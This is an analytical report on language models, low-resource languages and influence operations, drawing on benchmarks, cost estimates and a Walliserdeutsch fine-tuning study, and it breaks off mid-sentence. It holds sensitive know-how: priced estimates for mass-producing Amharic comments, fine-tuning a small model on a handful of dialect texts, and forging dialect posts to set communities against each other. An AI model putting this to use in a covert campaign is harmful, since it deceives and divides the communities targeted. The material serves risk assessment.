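# Language models in low-resource languages and the risk of influence operations

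## Influence operations and the protection once given by a little-used language

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. Governments, political factions and firms for hire run these operations, mostly on social media, where one person can pose as many. Until recently, people had to write the posts, comments and fake news articles. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that writing. They learn to produce text by predicting the next word across enormous collections of text.

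Language models write best in the languages most common in their training data, especially English. For some years, speakers of Icelandic, Amharic or Swiss German seemed partly protected from influence operations because few outsiders and no machines could write convincingly in their languages. Models have since improved in languages with little training data, and how much protection remains depends on what provided it.

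### How an operation runs

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define influence operations by their method, so the message may be true or false, and the people behind it may be foreigners or fellow citizens. In 2021, Twitter removed a campaign that supported the Tanzanian government and worked partly by filing false copyright complaints against Tanzanian activists.

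Operators first choose an audience, sometimes a very narrow one. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, posed as Black Americans to reach Black Americans and as conservative activists to reach conservatives. Iranian agents joined small Israeli WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Operators then invent personas or set up an outlet that looks like a news organisation. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran a site called Inside Syria Media Center and invented some of its journalists.

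Language matters most at the writing stage. A short post has to sound like the person supposedly posting it, and investigators often catch false accounts through small slips, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a real speaker would type an apostrophe. Long articles take time and skill, and shortcuts are risky. The invented journalists of Inside Syria Media Center began to plagiarise each other, and an editor who had received one of their submissions noticed and started asking questions. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for. Some of those freelancers looked into the outlets, and that operation collapsed too.

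Operators then distribute the story through networks of accounts that post, reply and promote hashtags. They used to paste the same text from hundreds of accounts, which made the networks easy to spot. Operators don't control the last stage, in which a respectable publication may pick up the story and pass it on to readers with no trace of where it began. Researchers call this process narrative laundering.

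### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders can rarely tell how an influence operation affected people's beliefs, but they can see how far its material spread. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, uses this to sort operations into six categories.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
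| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities across several social media platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream news coverage |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

An operation can reach a high category without a large audience. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. This seems to be Category Six by Nimmo's definitions, since people turned up in the street.

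The categories also don't account for the share of a population that an operation reaches, which matters for small languages. The Iceland chapter of *Russia's Information Influence Operations in the Nordic – Baltic Region*, by Ahonen, Bilal and colleagues (2024), describes overworked newsrooms where generalist journalists often republish politicians' Facebook posts on the country's main news sites with little added context. A planted story might therefore reach Category Four in Iceland with much less effort than in Germany.

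*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) raises a different objection, that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits poorly when operators use AI to build relationships with a few people or settle into a community. A low category may therefore mean either that an operation failed or that its operators never sought a large audience.

### What makes a language low-resource

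A low-resource language is one with little digitised text or labelled data for training and testing models, however many people speak it. In *Lost in Translation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) put English far ahead of all other languages in available data, followed by a handful such as Spanish, Chinese and German. They class Russian, Hebrew and Vietnamese as medium-resource, and Amharic, Swahili and Haitian Creole as low-resource. Amharic and Swahili each have tens of millions of speakers, far more than Hebrew, but less data.

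A language's low-resource label can also change without any increase in speakers. IES (2026), a research institute in Lublin, classes Estonian, which has about 1.3 million speakers, as low-resource, but according to The European Correspondent's *Estonian and big tech* (2025), Estonia has given Meta nearly four billion words of text for use in its models. Most languages have no state able to do this. Erdocia and Walsh (2026), in *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, class roughly 90 per cent of the world's 7,000 or so languages as low-resource and find meaningful amounts of AI training data for only about a hundred.

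The text available in these languages may be of poor quality. Nicholas and Bhatia describe mistranslated or nonsensical pages scraped from the web, and collections that contain little beyond religious texts and Wikipedia. Religious texts and encyclopaedias do little to prepare a model to write arguments in a comment thread.

Developers partly make up for the shortage of text through cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses skills it learned mostly from text in other languages. Transfer can carry over associations that don't fit the new language. For example, Nicholas and Bhatia note that a model may link the word "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word, *uso*, can be an insult.

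A model's ability to understand text in a language (comprehension) differs from its ability to write text that native speakers accept (generation). A model can often work out what a Lithuanian sentence means from a few familiar words, but to write one it must get every ending right, and IES reports that global models have trouble with inflection and coherence in the Baltic languages. An operator needs comprehension to follow a debate and generation to join it under a false name.

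A model that writes the standard language well may still not pass for a local speaker. Dialects, the regional or social varieties of a language, are rarely written down and often have no fixed spelling, so models have little text to learn them from. Many people also code-switch, mixing two or more languages within a conversation or sentence, as Hindi-English speakers in India and Tagalog-English speakers in the Philippines do. Flawless textbook Tagalog may therefore stand out in a Manila group chat.

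### The claim that a small language protects

The language barrier is the difficulty and cost that outsiders face in writing convincingly in a community's language. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023), a review from the Swiss defence establishment's Cyber-Defence Campus, said that Switzerland's many written dialects and local peculiarities had kept it out of reach of influence operations. Correct standard German is not enough for an outsider to write convincingly there, because friends in Bern, for example, text each other in dialect. The review warned that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts, could change the situation. A later study of Walliserdeutsch, the dialect of the upper Valais, took up that possibility.

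Others have made weaker versions of the claim. In their chapter on Iceland, Silja Bára Ómarsdóttir and Jón Gunnar Ólafsson argue that a campaign aimed at mainstream Icelandic opinion would have to run largely in Icelandic. In late 2024 they judged that machine translation and chatbots could not yet produce persuasive material in Icelandic, but said this judgement should be revisited regularly. Kuwahara (2025) says the language barrier, a long closed-door policy on immigration and trust in traditional media have made Japan harder to infiltrate.

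Japanese can be a barrier to foreigners without being one to language models, because there is an enormous supply of Japanese text. How much the language has protected Japan from influence operations is disputed. In a 2024 article summarised by Hitotsubashi University, Maiko Ichihara and Tetsuro Kobayashi agreed that language played a role but gave more weight to Japanese scepticism about online information and reluctance to discuss politics online. A year later, in *Japan's Upper House Election Reveals how Russian Influence Operations Infecting AI*, Ichihara described reports of Russian bots active in the July 2025 campaign. X froze the five accounts in question within a day.

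Finland comes closest to showing how a little-used language can protect against influence operations. As the country sought to join NATO, a slogan against membership spread on Twitter with the wrong Finnish verb in it. The mistake and the many new accounts repeating it exposed the campaign, and Canada's National Observer reports that it became a national joke. Many people suspected that pro-Kremlin actors had used Google Translate, but the origin remained unknown. An earlier investigation by Yle Kioski, a project of the Finnish public broadcaster, had found pro-Russia comments that closely resembled ordinary talk among Finns. The language made influence operations harder, but operators who could find competent writers of Finnish overcame that difficulty well before language models arrived.

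Put as strongly as possible, the protection claim runs as follows. Outsiders need native writers to produce convincing text. Such writers are scarce and may expose the operation, and anything less than native text neither persuades people nor escapes notice. That bundles together five claims, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. Outsiders could not write fluently. Their text contained errors that native readers would catch.
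2. They could not sound local. Even clean text lacked the dialect, mixed speech, slang and local references that members of the community use.
3. They could not change minds, because readers gave little weight to arguments from someone who was so plainly not one of them.
4. They could not reach people. Without trusted accounts, outlets or local partners, their material stayed where they had posted it.
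5. They could not evade detection, since slips in the language alerted readers, journalists and platforms.

Fluency, reach, persuasion and concealment each require different evidence. A high benchmark score in Amharic is evidence of fluency but not of reach. Persuasion experiments usually put the text directly in front of volunteers, so they do not test whether an operation could reach people or stay hidden. Operations that investigators uncover prove that someone made the attempt, but they are a skewed sample because the best-hidden operations are missing. In the slogan affair, a model that got the Finnish verb right would have removed one of the two clues, but the other, the crowd of accounts a few weeks old, would have remained.

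### The claim that thin resources meant exposure

Some researchers think a little-used language leaves its speakers more exposed to influence operations rather than protecting them. Erdocia and Walsh argue that false material can circulate longest without correction in the languages with the least moderation, fact-checking and language technology, a problem they call a structural protection gap. *Countering Disinformation in Minority and Minoritized Language Communities* (Aira Fox and Cetina Presuel, 2024), a NATO-funded report, connects this gap with data voids, which are subjects or languages with so little reliable text that a small amount of planted material can dominate them. A voter who searches for election rules and finds nothing trustworthy in her own language will rely on what she finds on social media. Aspen Digital's *Language-Based Influence Operations* (2024), a checklist for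 election officials, newsrooms and platforms, adds that people may more readily accept false claims made in their preferred language, but it does not measure the effect.

The history of Myanmar supports the argument. In 2017, posts in Burmese inciting hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread on Facebook as the army drove hundreds of thousands of them out of the country. Nicholas and Bhatia list Myanmar among the countries where critics faulted online services for not acting more aggressively against content that incited violence and genocide. The people who wrote the posts knew Burmese and did not need a language model, while the difficulty of the language hampered Facebook's moderation.

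This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a little-used language is simply safe, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the language barrier hindered outsiders. The barrier made it harder to write in Burmese, while weak defences made everything afterwards easier for anyone who could. If both descriptions are right, a language model that writes good Burmese is a greater risk than either alone would suggest, because it removes the barrier and leaves the weak defences in place.

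How much language models raise the risk depends on whether people get their news in the little-used language. Erdocia and Walsh point out that virtually all Irish speakers also get information in English, so there is no isolated Irish-language audience to radicalise. Falsehoods reach them in English, and are more often about the Irish language than written in it. The language barrier can never have protected such communities much, though it could have mattered a good deal more for people who read only a little-used language.

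### The 2023 forecast

The paper by Goldstein and colleagues is the best-known early warning that language models could aid influence operations. It grew out of an October 2021 workshop of thirty specialists in AI, influence operations and policy. Its authors, some of whom worked for AI developers, called forecasting such effects "inherently speculative" and noted that they did not represent many of the communities at risk. They expected models to make propaganda cheaper and so attract more propagandists, to replace copied text with new variations, and to help writers who lacked "linguistic or cultural knowledge of their target".

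Their cost argument is simple enough to set out. Suppose a propagandist pays an hourly wage *w*. A person can write *L_h* posts an hour, or check *L_r* machine-written posts an hour, and a fraction *p* of the machine's posts are usable. A human-written post costs *w/L_h*. To get one usable machine post, the checker must read *1/p* drafts on average, at a cost of *w/(p × L_r)*. If generating the drafts costs next to nothing, the machine is cheaper whenever

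*L_r / L_h > 1/p*

If one in five of a language model's drafts is usable, an influence operation saves time by using the model as long as reading five drafts takes less time than writing one post.

The paper did not apply this to small languages, but the inequality helps explain the barrier. Where a model writes badly, *p* is low. If one draft in twenty is usable, the model saves work only if the checker can read more than twenty posts in the time it takes to write one. The calculation also assumes a checker who can read the language. An outsider without such a checker has to publish the drafts unread, which is roughly what the suspected users of Google Translate did in Finland. A model that occasionally writes a good paragraph of Amharic therefore changes little. The barrier falls when nearly every paragraph is good, because the operator can then do without an Amharic speaker.

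In 2023 that looked some way off for most languages. Goldstein and colleagues listed twelve leading models as of September 2022. Six worked mainly in English, three in Chinese, one in Korean and one in Russian, and only BLOOM was multilingual. They concluded that operations using such models would be best able to target speakers of languages well represented in the training data. They acknowledged that a model could write well in several languages if it had seen enough text in each, but left open how much was enough and how far transfer from English could make up for a shortage.

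## Benchmark evidence on how far models have improved in low-resource languages

By late 2026, transfer from English had made up for most of the shortage of text in other languages when models answered exam questions. Anthropic's best model answers them nearly as well in Hindi, Swahili and even Yoruba as in English. There is less evidence on writing, and it suggests slower progress.

### How cross-lingual transfer works

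A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation, which are the same for every language. Storing a fact separately for English and Swahili would waste capacity, so training tends to make the lists for words with the same meaning more similar, and the middle layers of a multilingual model work largely on meanings that several languages share. If a model has learned from English text that insulin lowers blood sugar, it can use that fact to answer a question in Swahili, as long as it can map the Swahili words onto the shared representation.

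Transfer from English helps models understand Swahili more than it helps them write it. To write Swahili, a model's last layers have to turn meaning back into Swahili words, and English text helps little with that.

Text in a related language can help a model learn a low-resource one. Swahili and Zulu, for example, are both Bantu languages and sort their nouns into classes in a similar way, so a model trained on plenty of text in one has already learned something useful for the other. *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer for grammar. Native speakers marked up the grammatical structure of sentences in nine African languages, and the researchers trained a model on marked-up sentences in one language and tested it on languages in which it had seen none. Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with mostly English vocabulary, was the best source language overall, although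 the model trained on it also had extra training sentences. Romanian was the best non-African source, ahead of English and French, so the language with the most data does not always transfer best.

Developers can also create training data by machine-translating English documents or having a strong model write new passages in the target language. This is cheap, but the new text inherits the errors of the system that produced it, and translated text often keeps English phrasing. The method therefore works worst in languages with little existing text, where it is most needed.

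Anyone with a copy of a model can also fine-tune it on text in the target language. Buzaaba and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small downloadable model from Google, on part of a collection of fewer than 10,000 marked-up sentences. Its accuracy at grammatical analysis rose from 33.9 to 58.0 per cent, close to the 59.2 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's much larger commercial model. The fine-tuned model was trained on the exact task, so the gain may not carry over to writing, but it shows how much a small model can improve with a modest amount of data in the right languages. An influence operator would probably also start from a downloadable model, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning to new users, according to its price list, *Flagship models*.

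### Where transfer fails

Transfer from other languages in the training data can only supply features that those languages already have. Some African languages string several verbs together with no "and" between them, and in AfriSUD this pattern is concentrated in Kinyarwanda, Runyankore and Efik. With no worked examples in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro never labelled the construction correctly, though it linked the right words 46 per cent of the time. It correctly linked the small words that mark tense and aspect only 39 per cent of the time.

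Those figures probably understate the model's ability. AfriSUD's annotation scheme treats a word like "will" as governing the main verb, while the better-known scheme does the reverse, so a model could understand a sentence and still mark the link in the wrong direction. Most native speakers would also fail the test, since few have studied this kind of grammar.

Rare scripts cause problems as soon as a model's tokeniser splits text into tokens. Developers fix the list of tokens before training and favour common sequences, so a common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a script that the list barely covers breaks into many. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran the same sentences in 19 African languages through eleven tokenisers. With GPT-5's tokeniser, Swahili needed 1.54 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic, which has its own script, needed 7.36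 times as many, and N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, 8.92 times. A model that can process about 105,000 English words at once can therefore process only about 14,000 Amharic words.

Somide found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.04) between the number of tokens a language needs and GPT-4o's scores on three tests in 15 languages. GPT-4o averaged 59.3 per cent in Amharic and 37.0 per cent in Wolof, although Wolof uses the Latin alphabet and needs only 1.52 times as many tokens as English. Somide's explanation is that the training data contained a reasonable amount of Amharic and hardly any Wolof.

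All three tests measured understanding or reasoning, but the damage may be to writing. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, found that Gemini 2.0 could sort Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but was much weaker at translating into Amharic. They suspect tokenisation is the cause. The problem is fixable, since Gemma 4, whose larger token list covers the script better, needs only 2.47 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English. N'Ko has seen less progress. Ten of the eleven tokenisers needed 8.6 to 8.9 times as many tokens for it as for English, and only Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did noticeably better.

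### Claude's scores, language by language

Anthropic regularly publishes its Claude models' results in different languages on MMLU, a large set of four-option questions in subjects from law to physics. It reports each result as a percentage of the same model's score in English, so 90 means the model got nine-tenths as many questions right as it did in English. The figures below come from an older version of the company's documentation for the 2024 models and a later edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* for the 2025 models. Both used the same questions, which professional translators had translated into 14 languages. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model and Sonnet is its mid-sized one.

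| Language | Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | Sonnet 4.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.1 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 96.7 |
| Bengali | 72.9 | 90.4 | 85.9 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 64.7 | 78.3 | 83.9 | 91.1 |
| Yoruba | 46.1 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 79.7 |

Scores rose in every language within about a year. The small model gained least in Yoruba, which has the least text of the four languages. Even its low starting score there, 46.1 per cent of its English score, overstates its ability, because blind guessing would get 25 per cent of the questions right. If Haiku 3.5 got 80 per cent right in English, it would have got about 37 per cent right in Yoruba.

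The Sonnet models improved most in Yoruba, but not steadily. Anthropic reported a Yoruba score of 76.7 for Sonnet 3.7, which came between the two models in the table, so about four-fifths of the improvement came with that model. Sonnet 3.7 also introduced extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Some of the progress may therefore come from more careful reading rather than better knowledge of Yoruba, though the result is much the same for users.

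The newest edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* uses another test, Global-MMLU, which extends the same exam to 42 languages.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

No model appears in both tables, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise from 46.1 to 98.5 came from better models and how much from the change of test. The newer models also ran at their highest effort setting, and Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that a model did not answer. These omissions were at most 1.7 per cent of the questions behind any score, but Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is only 1.5 per cent below its English score, so the omissions could be as large as the gap.

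Even so, the newer table alone shows that the strongest Claude model has almost no comprehension gap left on this exam in any of these languages. Cheaper models still have a gap, and Haiku 5.5 scores 13 per cent lower in Yoruba than in English.

The exam suits cross-lingual transfer very well because the questions were written in English and English-language textbooks cover most of the answers. A model only needs to understand the Yoruba question well enough to recognise something it learned in English and choose a letter. The questions have also been public since 2020, so a model may have seen many of the English originals in training.

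### Independent tests in African languages

Outside researchers tend to publish results for models at least a generation older than the newest. AfroBench, the best-known independent benchmark for African languages, covers 64 of them with 15 kinds of task. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) summarises its results for Lelapa AI, which helped to build the benchmark. Models did far better in English, scores rose with the amount of digital text in a language, and models trained for a single task could beat much larger general ones.

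Azime and colleagues published their report in October 2026, but the models in it date from 2024 and early 2025. They drew partly on AfroBench-Lite, a shorter version of AfroBench with seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0 in the African languages and 81.0 in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 66.5 and 79.7. The gap depends heavily on the task. GPT-4.1 scored 84.8 at sorting African-language texts by topic, against 89.7 in English, but only 59.9 in mathematics, against 82.4 in English.

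These averages are a poor guide to which model is best. Meta's Llama 4 scored 11.2 per cent on general-knowledge questions in English, well below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the scoring software failed to recognise many of its answers. Comparing successive versions of one model family is safer. Google's Gemma 3 improved on Gemma 2 in African languages with no increase in size. Between the 27-billion-parameter versions (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average in African languages rose from 43.5 to 52.6, while the English average slipped from 80.6 to 79.5.

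The newer Gemma did worse on one task, translating into African languages, where its score fell from 39.1 to 33.1. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a model can improve at understanding these languages without improving at writing them.

Every model that Azime and colleagues tested struggled to translate into African languages. They attribute this to the task, which requires understanding one language and producing another, while the other tasks mostly involve picking an answer. GPT-4.1 scored 47.3 on translation, against 73.1 on the English baseline. These scores measure how closely the output matches a human translation, not the percentage of sentences translated correctly. Gemini 2.0 did best in Swahili and badly in Yoruba, but Azime and colleagues attribute the Yoruba result to known faults in the test sentences, so it may reveal little about the model's ability in that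 language.

In a simpler check, GPT-4o received prompts in many African languages, and software identified the language of each reply. The model answered reliably in Swahili, but when prompted in Fon, Oromo, Tigrinya, Bambara and some other languages, it often switched to English or failed to answer. The exact rates are uncertain because language-identification software also makes mistakes in small languages, but a model that replies in English is no use to someone posing as a Bambara speaker.

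Azime and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's results in the 14 languages with the amount of text for each in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages used for training models. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, and Wolof ranked last. The researchers note that these figures are rough because they cover so few languages. African languages together make up less than half a per cent of FineWeb2's documents, compared with 13.3 per cent for Russian alone.

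AfriSUD tests more recent models from OpenAI and Google. For each word in a sentence, the model had to name the word on which it depends and label the relationship. In "she bought red shoes", for example, "red" depends on "shoes" as a modifier. The table gives the average percentage of words for which each model got both parts right, with no worked examples and with five.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
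|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 8.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 42.4 | 59.2 |

Stanza, a small program that Buzaaba and colleagues trained specifically for the task, scored 77.5 per cent. Two human annotators working separately on Kinyarwanda agreed on only 76.0 per cent of words, so a perfect score is not a realistic target, though in Runyankore agreement was 94.7 per cent. The newer models are clearly better than GPT-4o, and all of them do much better when given five examples, which suggests that much of the original failure was due to unfamiliarity with the marking scheme.

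AfriSUD shows that near-perfect scores on the Global-MMLU exam do not imply near-perfect command of a language. However, it involves different models and a much more unusual task, so it cannot show how large the remaining weakness is. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What 100,000 comments would cost

Amharic's heavy use of tokens matters to an operator because developers charge by the token. Suppose someone has 100,000 English comments of 60 tokens each and wants a model to rewrite them in another language. The model reads 6 million tokens. If GPT-6 models cut text up as GPT-5 does, Somide's ratios imply that it writes about 9.2 million tokens in Swahili or 44.2 million in Amharic. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6.2 Sol, its mid-priced model. The sums are:

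- Swahili: 6 × $2 + 9.24 × $10 = $104
- Amharic: 6 × $2 + 44.16 × $10 = $454

The same jobs would cost $418 and $1,814 with GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40. They would cost about $5 and $23 with GPT-6 Luna, which an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists at $0.10 and $0.50. Luna is the cheapest of the three, but its prose may be worse, because on Anthropic's evidence small models lag most in languages like Yoruba.

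The Amharic figures are probably too high. Somide's ratios count tokens per word, and one Amharic or Swahili word often expresses what takes several words in English, so a translated comment should contain fewer words than the original. However, sending 200 tokens of instructions with every comment would add $40 at Sol's rate, and developers generally charge for the text a model produces while thinking, which can be much longer than the comment. Even if the true cost were five times higher, a small political campaign could afford it.

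Human translation costs far more. At Somide's figure of 1.22 tokens per English word, the comments come to about 4.9 million words. A translator who translates 2,500 words a day would need almost 2,000 working days. Even at one cent a word, which would be very low pay, the job would cost about $49,000, more than 100 times the Amharic bill on Sol.

Prices are also still falling. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 per cent, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs less than half as much.

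The cost of generating text is therefore no longer much of a barrier, even in Amharic. The remaining barrier is the cost of checking it, the other half of the inequality that Goldstein and colleagues used. Reading all 100,000 comments at a pace equal to 200 English words a minute would take one person about 410 hours, or ten full working weeks. Even at $5 an hour, that would cost about $2,050, several times as much as generating the comments.

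### What the tests leave out

No score in the Claude tables measures how a model's Yoruba reads to a Yoruba speaker. A model can answer 98 multiple-choice questions correctly in Yoruba for every 100 it gets right in English and still write stiff, bookish sentences that people would be unlikely to post. Translation scores come closer, but they reward similarity to one human translator's wording, so an awkward sentence that closely matches that wording can score higher than a natural one phrased differently.

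The test material is also unlike social media. Seven of the nine AfriSUD collections come from news text, and an eighth, for Efik, from school primers. People commenting online may write differently. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) explains that whole generations in Senegal went to school only in French. Few people there follow the official spelling of their own languages, and spelling in social media posts is very inconsistent.

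Many languages have no test at all. Africa has more than 2,000 languages. FLORES-200, the collection of translated sentences behind many of these benchmarks, includes 57 of them, and a newer benchmark called SAHARA covers 517. Research is also uneven. One survey of more than 1,900 papers on African languages, cited by Mbaye and colleagues, found 32 on Wolof and practically none on Serer, Diola, Mandinka or Soninke, although all five are national languages of Senegal.

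Languages with many speakers can also lack benchmarks. More than a million people in Namibia and Angola speak Oshiwambo, a group of closely related Bantu languages, and about half of Namibian households use one at home. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) found no published translation benchmark for Oshiwambo and no support for it in Google Translate, DeepL or Microsoft Translator. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still produce plausible-looking Oshiwambo when asked. Küpers planned to release a 600-sentence test by the end of 2026, with native speakers rating the fluency of a sample of 50. Until such ratings exist, published evidence can't show whether the output would fool a reader in northern Namibia, though an influence operator could find out in an afternoon with the help of one Oshiwambo speaker.

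## Dialect, mixed speech and local knowledge: whether a model can pass for a local

People recognise members of their own community by dialect, spelling, the way they mix languages, and references that outsiders have no reason to know. Good models can now imitate some of this, including convincing Egyptian Arabic and natural mixtures of Hindi and English, at least for a sentence or two. In less documented dialects, they tend to revert to the standard language. Much of the evidence comes from a few raters and from models that are one to three years old.

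### The Walliserdeutsch experiment

The 2023 Swiss review that counted the country's dialects as a protection also warned that fine-tuning might remove that protection. Its lead author, Andrei Kucharavy, later helped to test this warning in *Low-Resource Languages LLM Disinformation is Within Reach* (Kucharavy, Seppey and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses Walliserdeutsch, a dialect that about 100,000 people speak and most other Swiss German speakers cannot follow. Walliserdeutsch has no standard spelling. People write words as they pronounce them, so spelling varies between places and generations, and speakers can often guess where a writer comes from. The French-speaking two-thirds of Valais's inhabitants can usually tell Walliserdeutsch from other Swiss dialects but cannot read or write it.

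The researchers imagined an operator who knows the region but does not speak the dialect and wants to make a fake social media account believable. They recruited four native speakers and four French speakers from the staff of one higher education institution in the canton. Each native speaker wrote three short news stories unaided, of the sort people share on Facebook, and then three more with Meta's Llama 2 70B. The French speakers used the same model to produce three stories each in the best Walliserdeutsch they could get from it, and they could use samples from the web. Finally, a French-speaking expert on language models fine-tuned Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B on 15 short Walliserdeutsch texts and generated stories with it. The expert also gave the same prompt to the original Llama 3 8B to see how much the fine-tuning contributed.

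The participants then graded the quality of the dialect in each text on the 1-to-6 scale used in Swiss schools. They also rated whether a machine or a person had written it, from −2 (certainly a machine) to +2 (certainly a person). Nobody rated their own texts, and the researchers did not reveal how many of the others came from a machine.

Prompting alone failed, as the native speakers easily told the prompted texts from the unaided ones. They also rated the stories native speakers had produced with Llama 2 as low as the French speakers' stories, so knowing the dialect did not help someone who relied on a model that could not write it. However, the native speakers who produced these stories were supposed to spend only about five minutes on each, and more patient editing might have improved them.

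The fine-tuned model did better. Two of the four native speakers were as confident that a person had written its texts as they were about the real ones, but as a group the four rated its dialect poorly and could still tell its texts from real ones. The French speakers could not reliably do so, although they had picked out the texts that other French speakers had generated by prompting.

A native speaker's review of the texts helps explain this result. The more convincing texts contained stretches of Standard German or other Swiss dialects. Real people also mix these in when they write Walliserdeutsch, because German has long been the region's written language. The less convincing texts contained nonsensical combinations of words that still looked right to outsiders.

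Kucharavy and colleagues conclude that their expert could pass for a Walliser among French speakers but not among Walliser. An operator might forge a hostile post in Walliserdeutsch, attach a French "translation" and use it to set one part of the canton against the other. French-speaking readers would only need to recognise the language of the original, not understand it. Operators may therefore be able to impersonate members of a small community to its neighbours before they can do so within the community itself.

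The study is small, and its title overstates its findings. Only four native speakers and three French speakers rated the texts, so confusing half the native raters means confusing two people. The researchers argue that the sample was large enough because their statistical tests found clear differences. But those tests treat every rating as independent, even though the same few people supplied them all.

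The French speakers also barely agreed with each other about which texts a person had written. They scored 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, while the native speakers scored 0.44. The French speakers may have failed to spot the fine-tuned model because its imitation was good, or because three people who disagreed so much could not have detected a modest difference. The native raters had written the stories that the expert drew on, so the model may have copied their colleagues' habits.

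Other features of the study probably make it understate the risk. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and far better ones are now free to download. The raters knew they were checking for machine-written text, while someone scrolling through a feed is not looking for it. It is harder to judge how far the result applies to other languages. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of German, which is closely related to Walliserdeutsch, but a language like Basque has no such relative.

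### The pull of the standard language

Most operators would start by asking an ordinary chatbot to write in dialect. The chatbot often produces the standard language with a few dialect features, because its training data contains far more standard text than dialect text and the standard word is usually the more likely prediction.

For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) needed Bavarian questions and answers. They tried nine models, most of them small, and chose GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, because it wrote the best dialect. A native speaker checked 100 of its question-and-answer pairs and found that 70 per cent of the questions were in plain Standard German, compared with 6 per cent of the answers. The researchers suspect that the model's training data contains far fewer questions than statements, and especially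 few questions in dialect.

Seventy-six dialect speakers rated nine machine-written answers and one human translation on scales from 0 to 3. The machine's answers averaged 1.1 for how much dialect they contained and 1.4 for whether the rater would say such a thing. The human translation scored 2.5 and 1.8. These figures are rough because there was only one human sentence for comparison, but the gap in the second score is small. Ratings were higher among people from the translator's own region, so even a genuine Bavarian sentence sounds slightly foreign to Bavarians from elsewhere. An impostor's odd phrasing can therefore pass for the dialect of another region.

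Models do much worse on vocabulary tests. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, took 2,351 words from a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. Given a word such as *Bitzelwasser* (sparkling water), the best of twelve downloadable models produced the right meaning 6.27 per cent of the time. It scored 91.69 per cent on a comparable test in English. Given the meaning, the best model produced the dialect word only 1.51 per cent of the time.

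This test is harder than the task an operator faces. The researchers gave the models single words without context, taken from a sixty-year-old book, in a dialect that has been losing its distinctive vocabulary. Younger people from Mainz might get many of the questions wrong too. The researchers tested no commercial models. Their results show that the models lack the dialect's old vocabulary, but an operator may not need it to write a comment under a football report.

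According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), the main multilingual benchmarks leave out dialects that have no international language code of their own, such as the German of South Tyrol in northern Italy. A model could therefore get better at such a dialect without anyone but its speakers noticing.

The best evidence comes from Arabic. Schools, newspapers and official documents use Modern Standard Arabic throughout the Arab world, while people talk, and often text, in dialects that differ from country to country. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) had models translate English sentences into standard Arabic and 15 national dialects. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's scores when the prompt asked only for Arabic and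 when it named the dialect.

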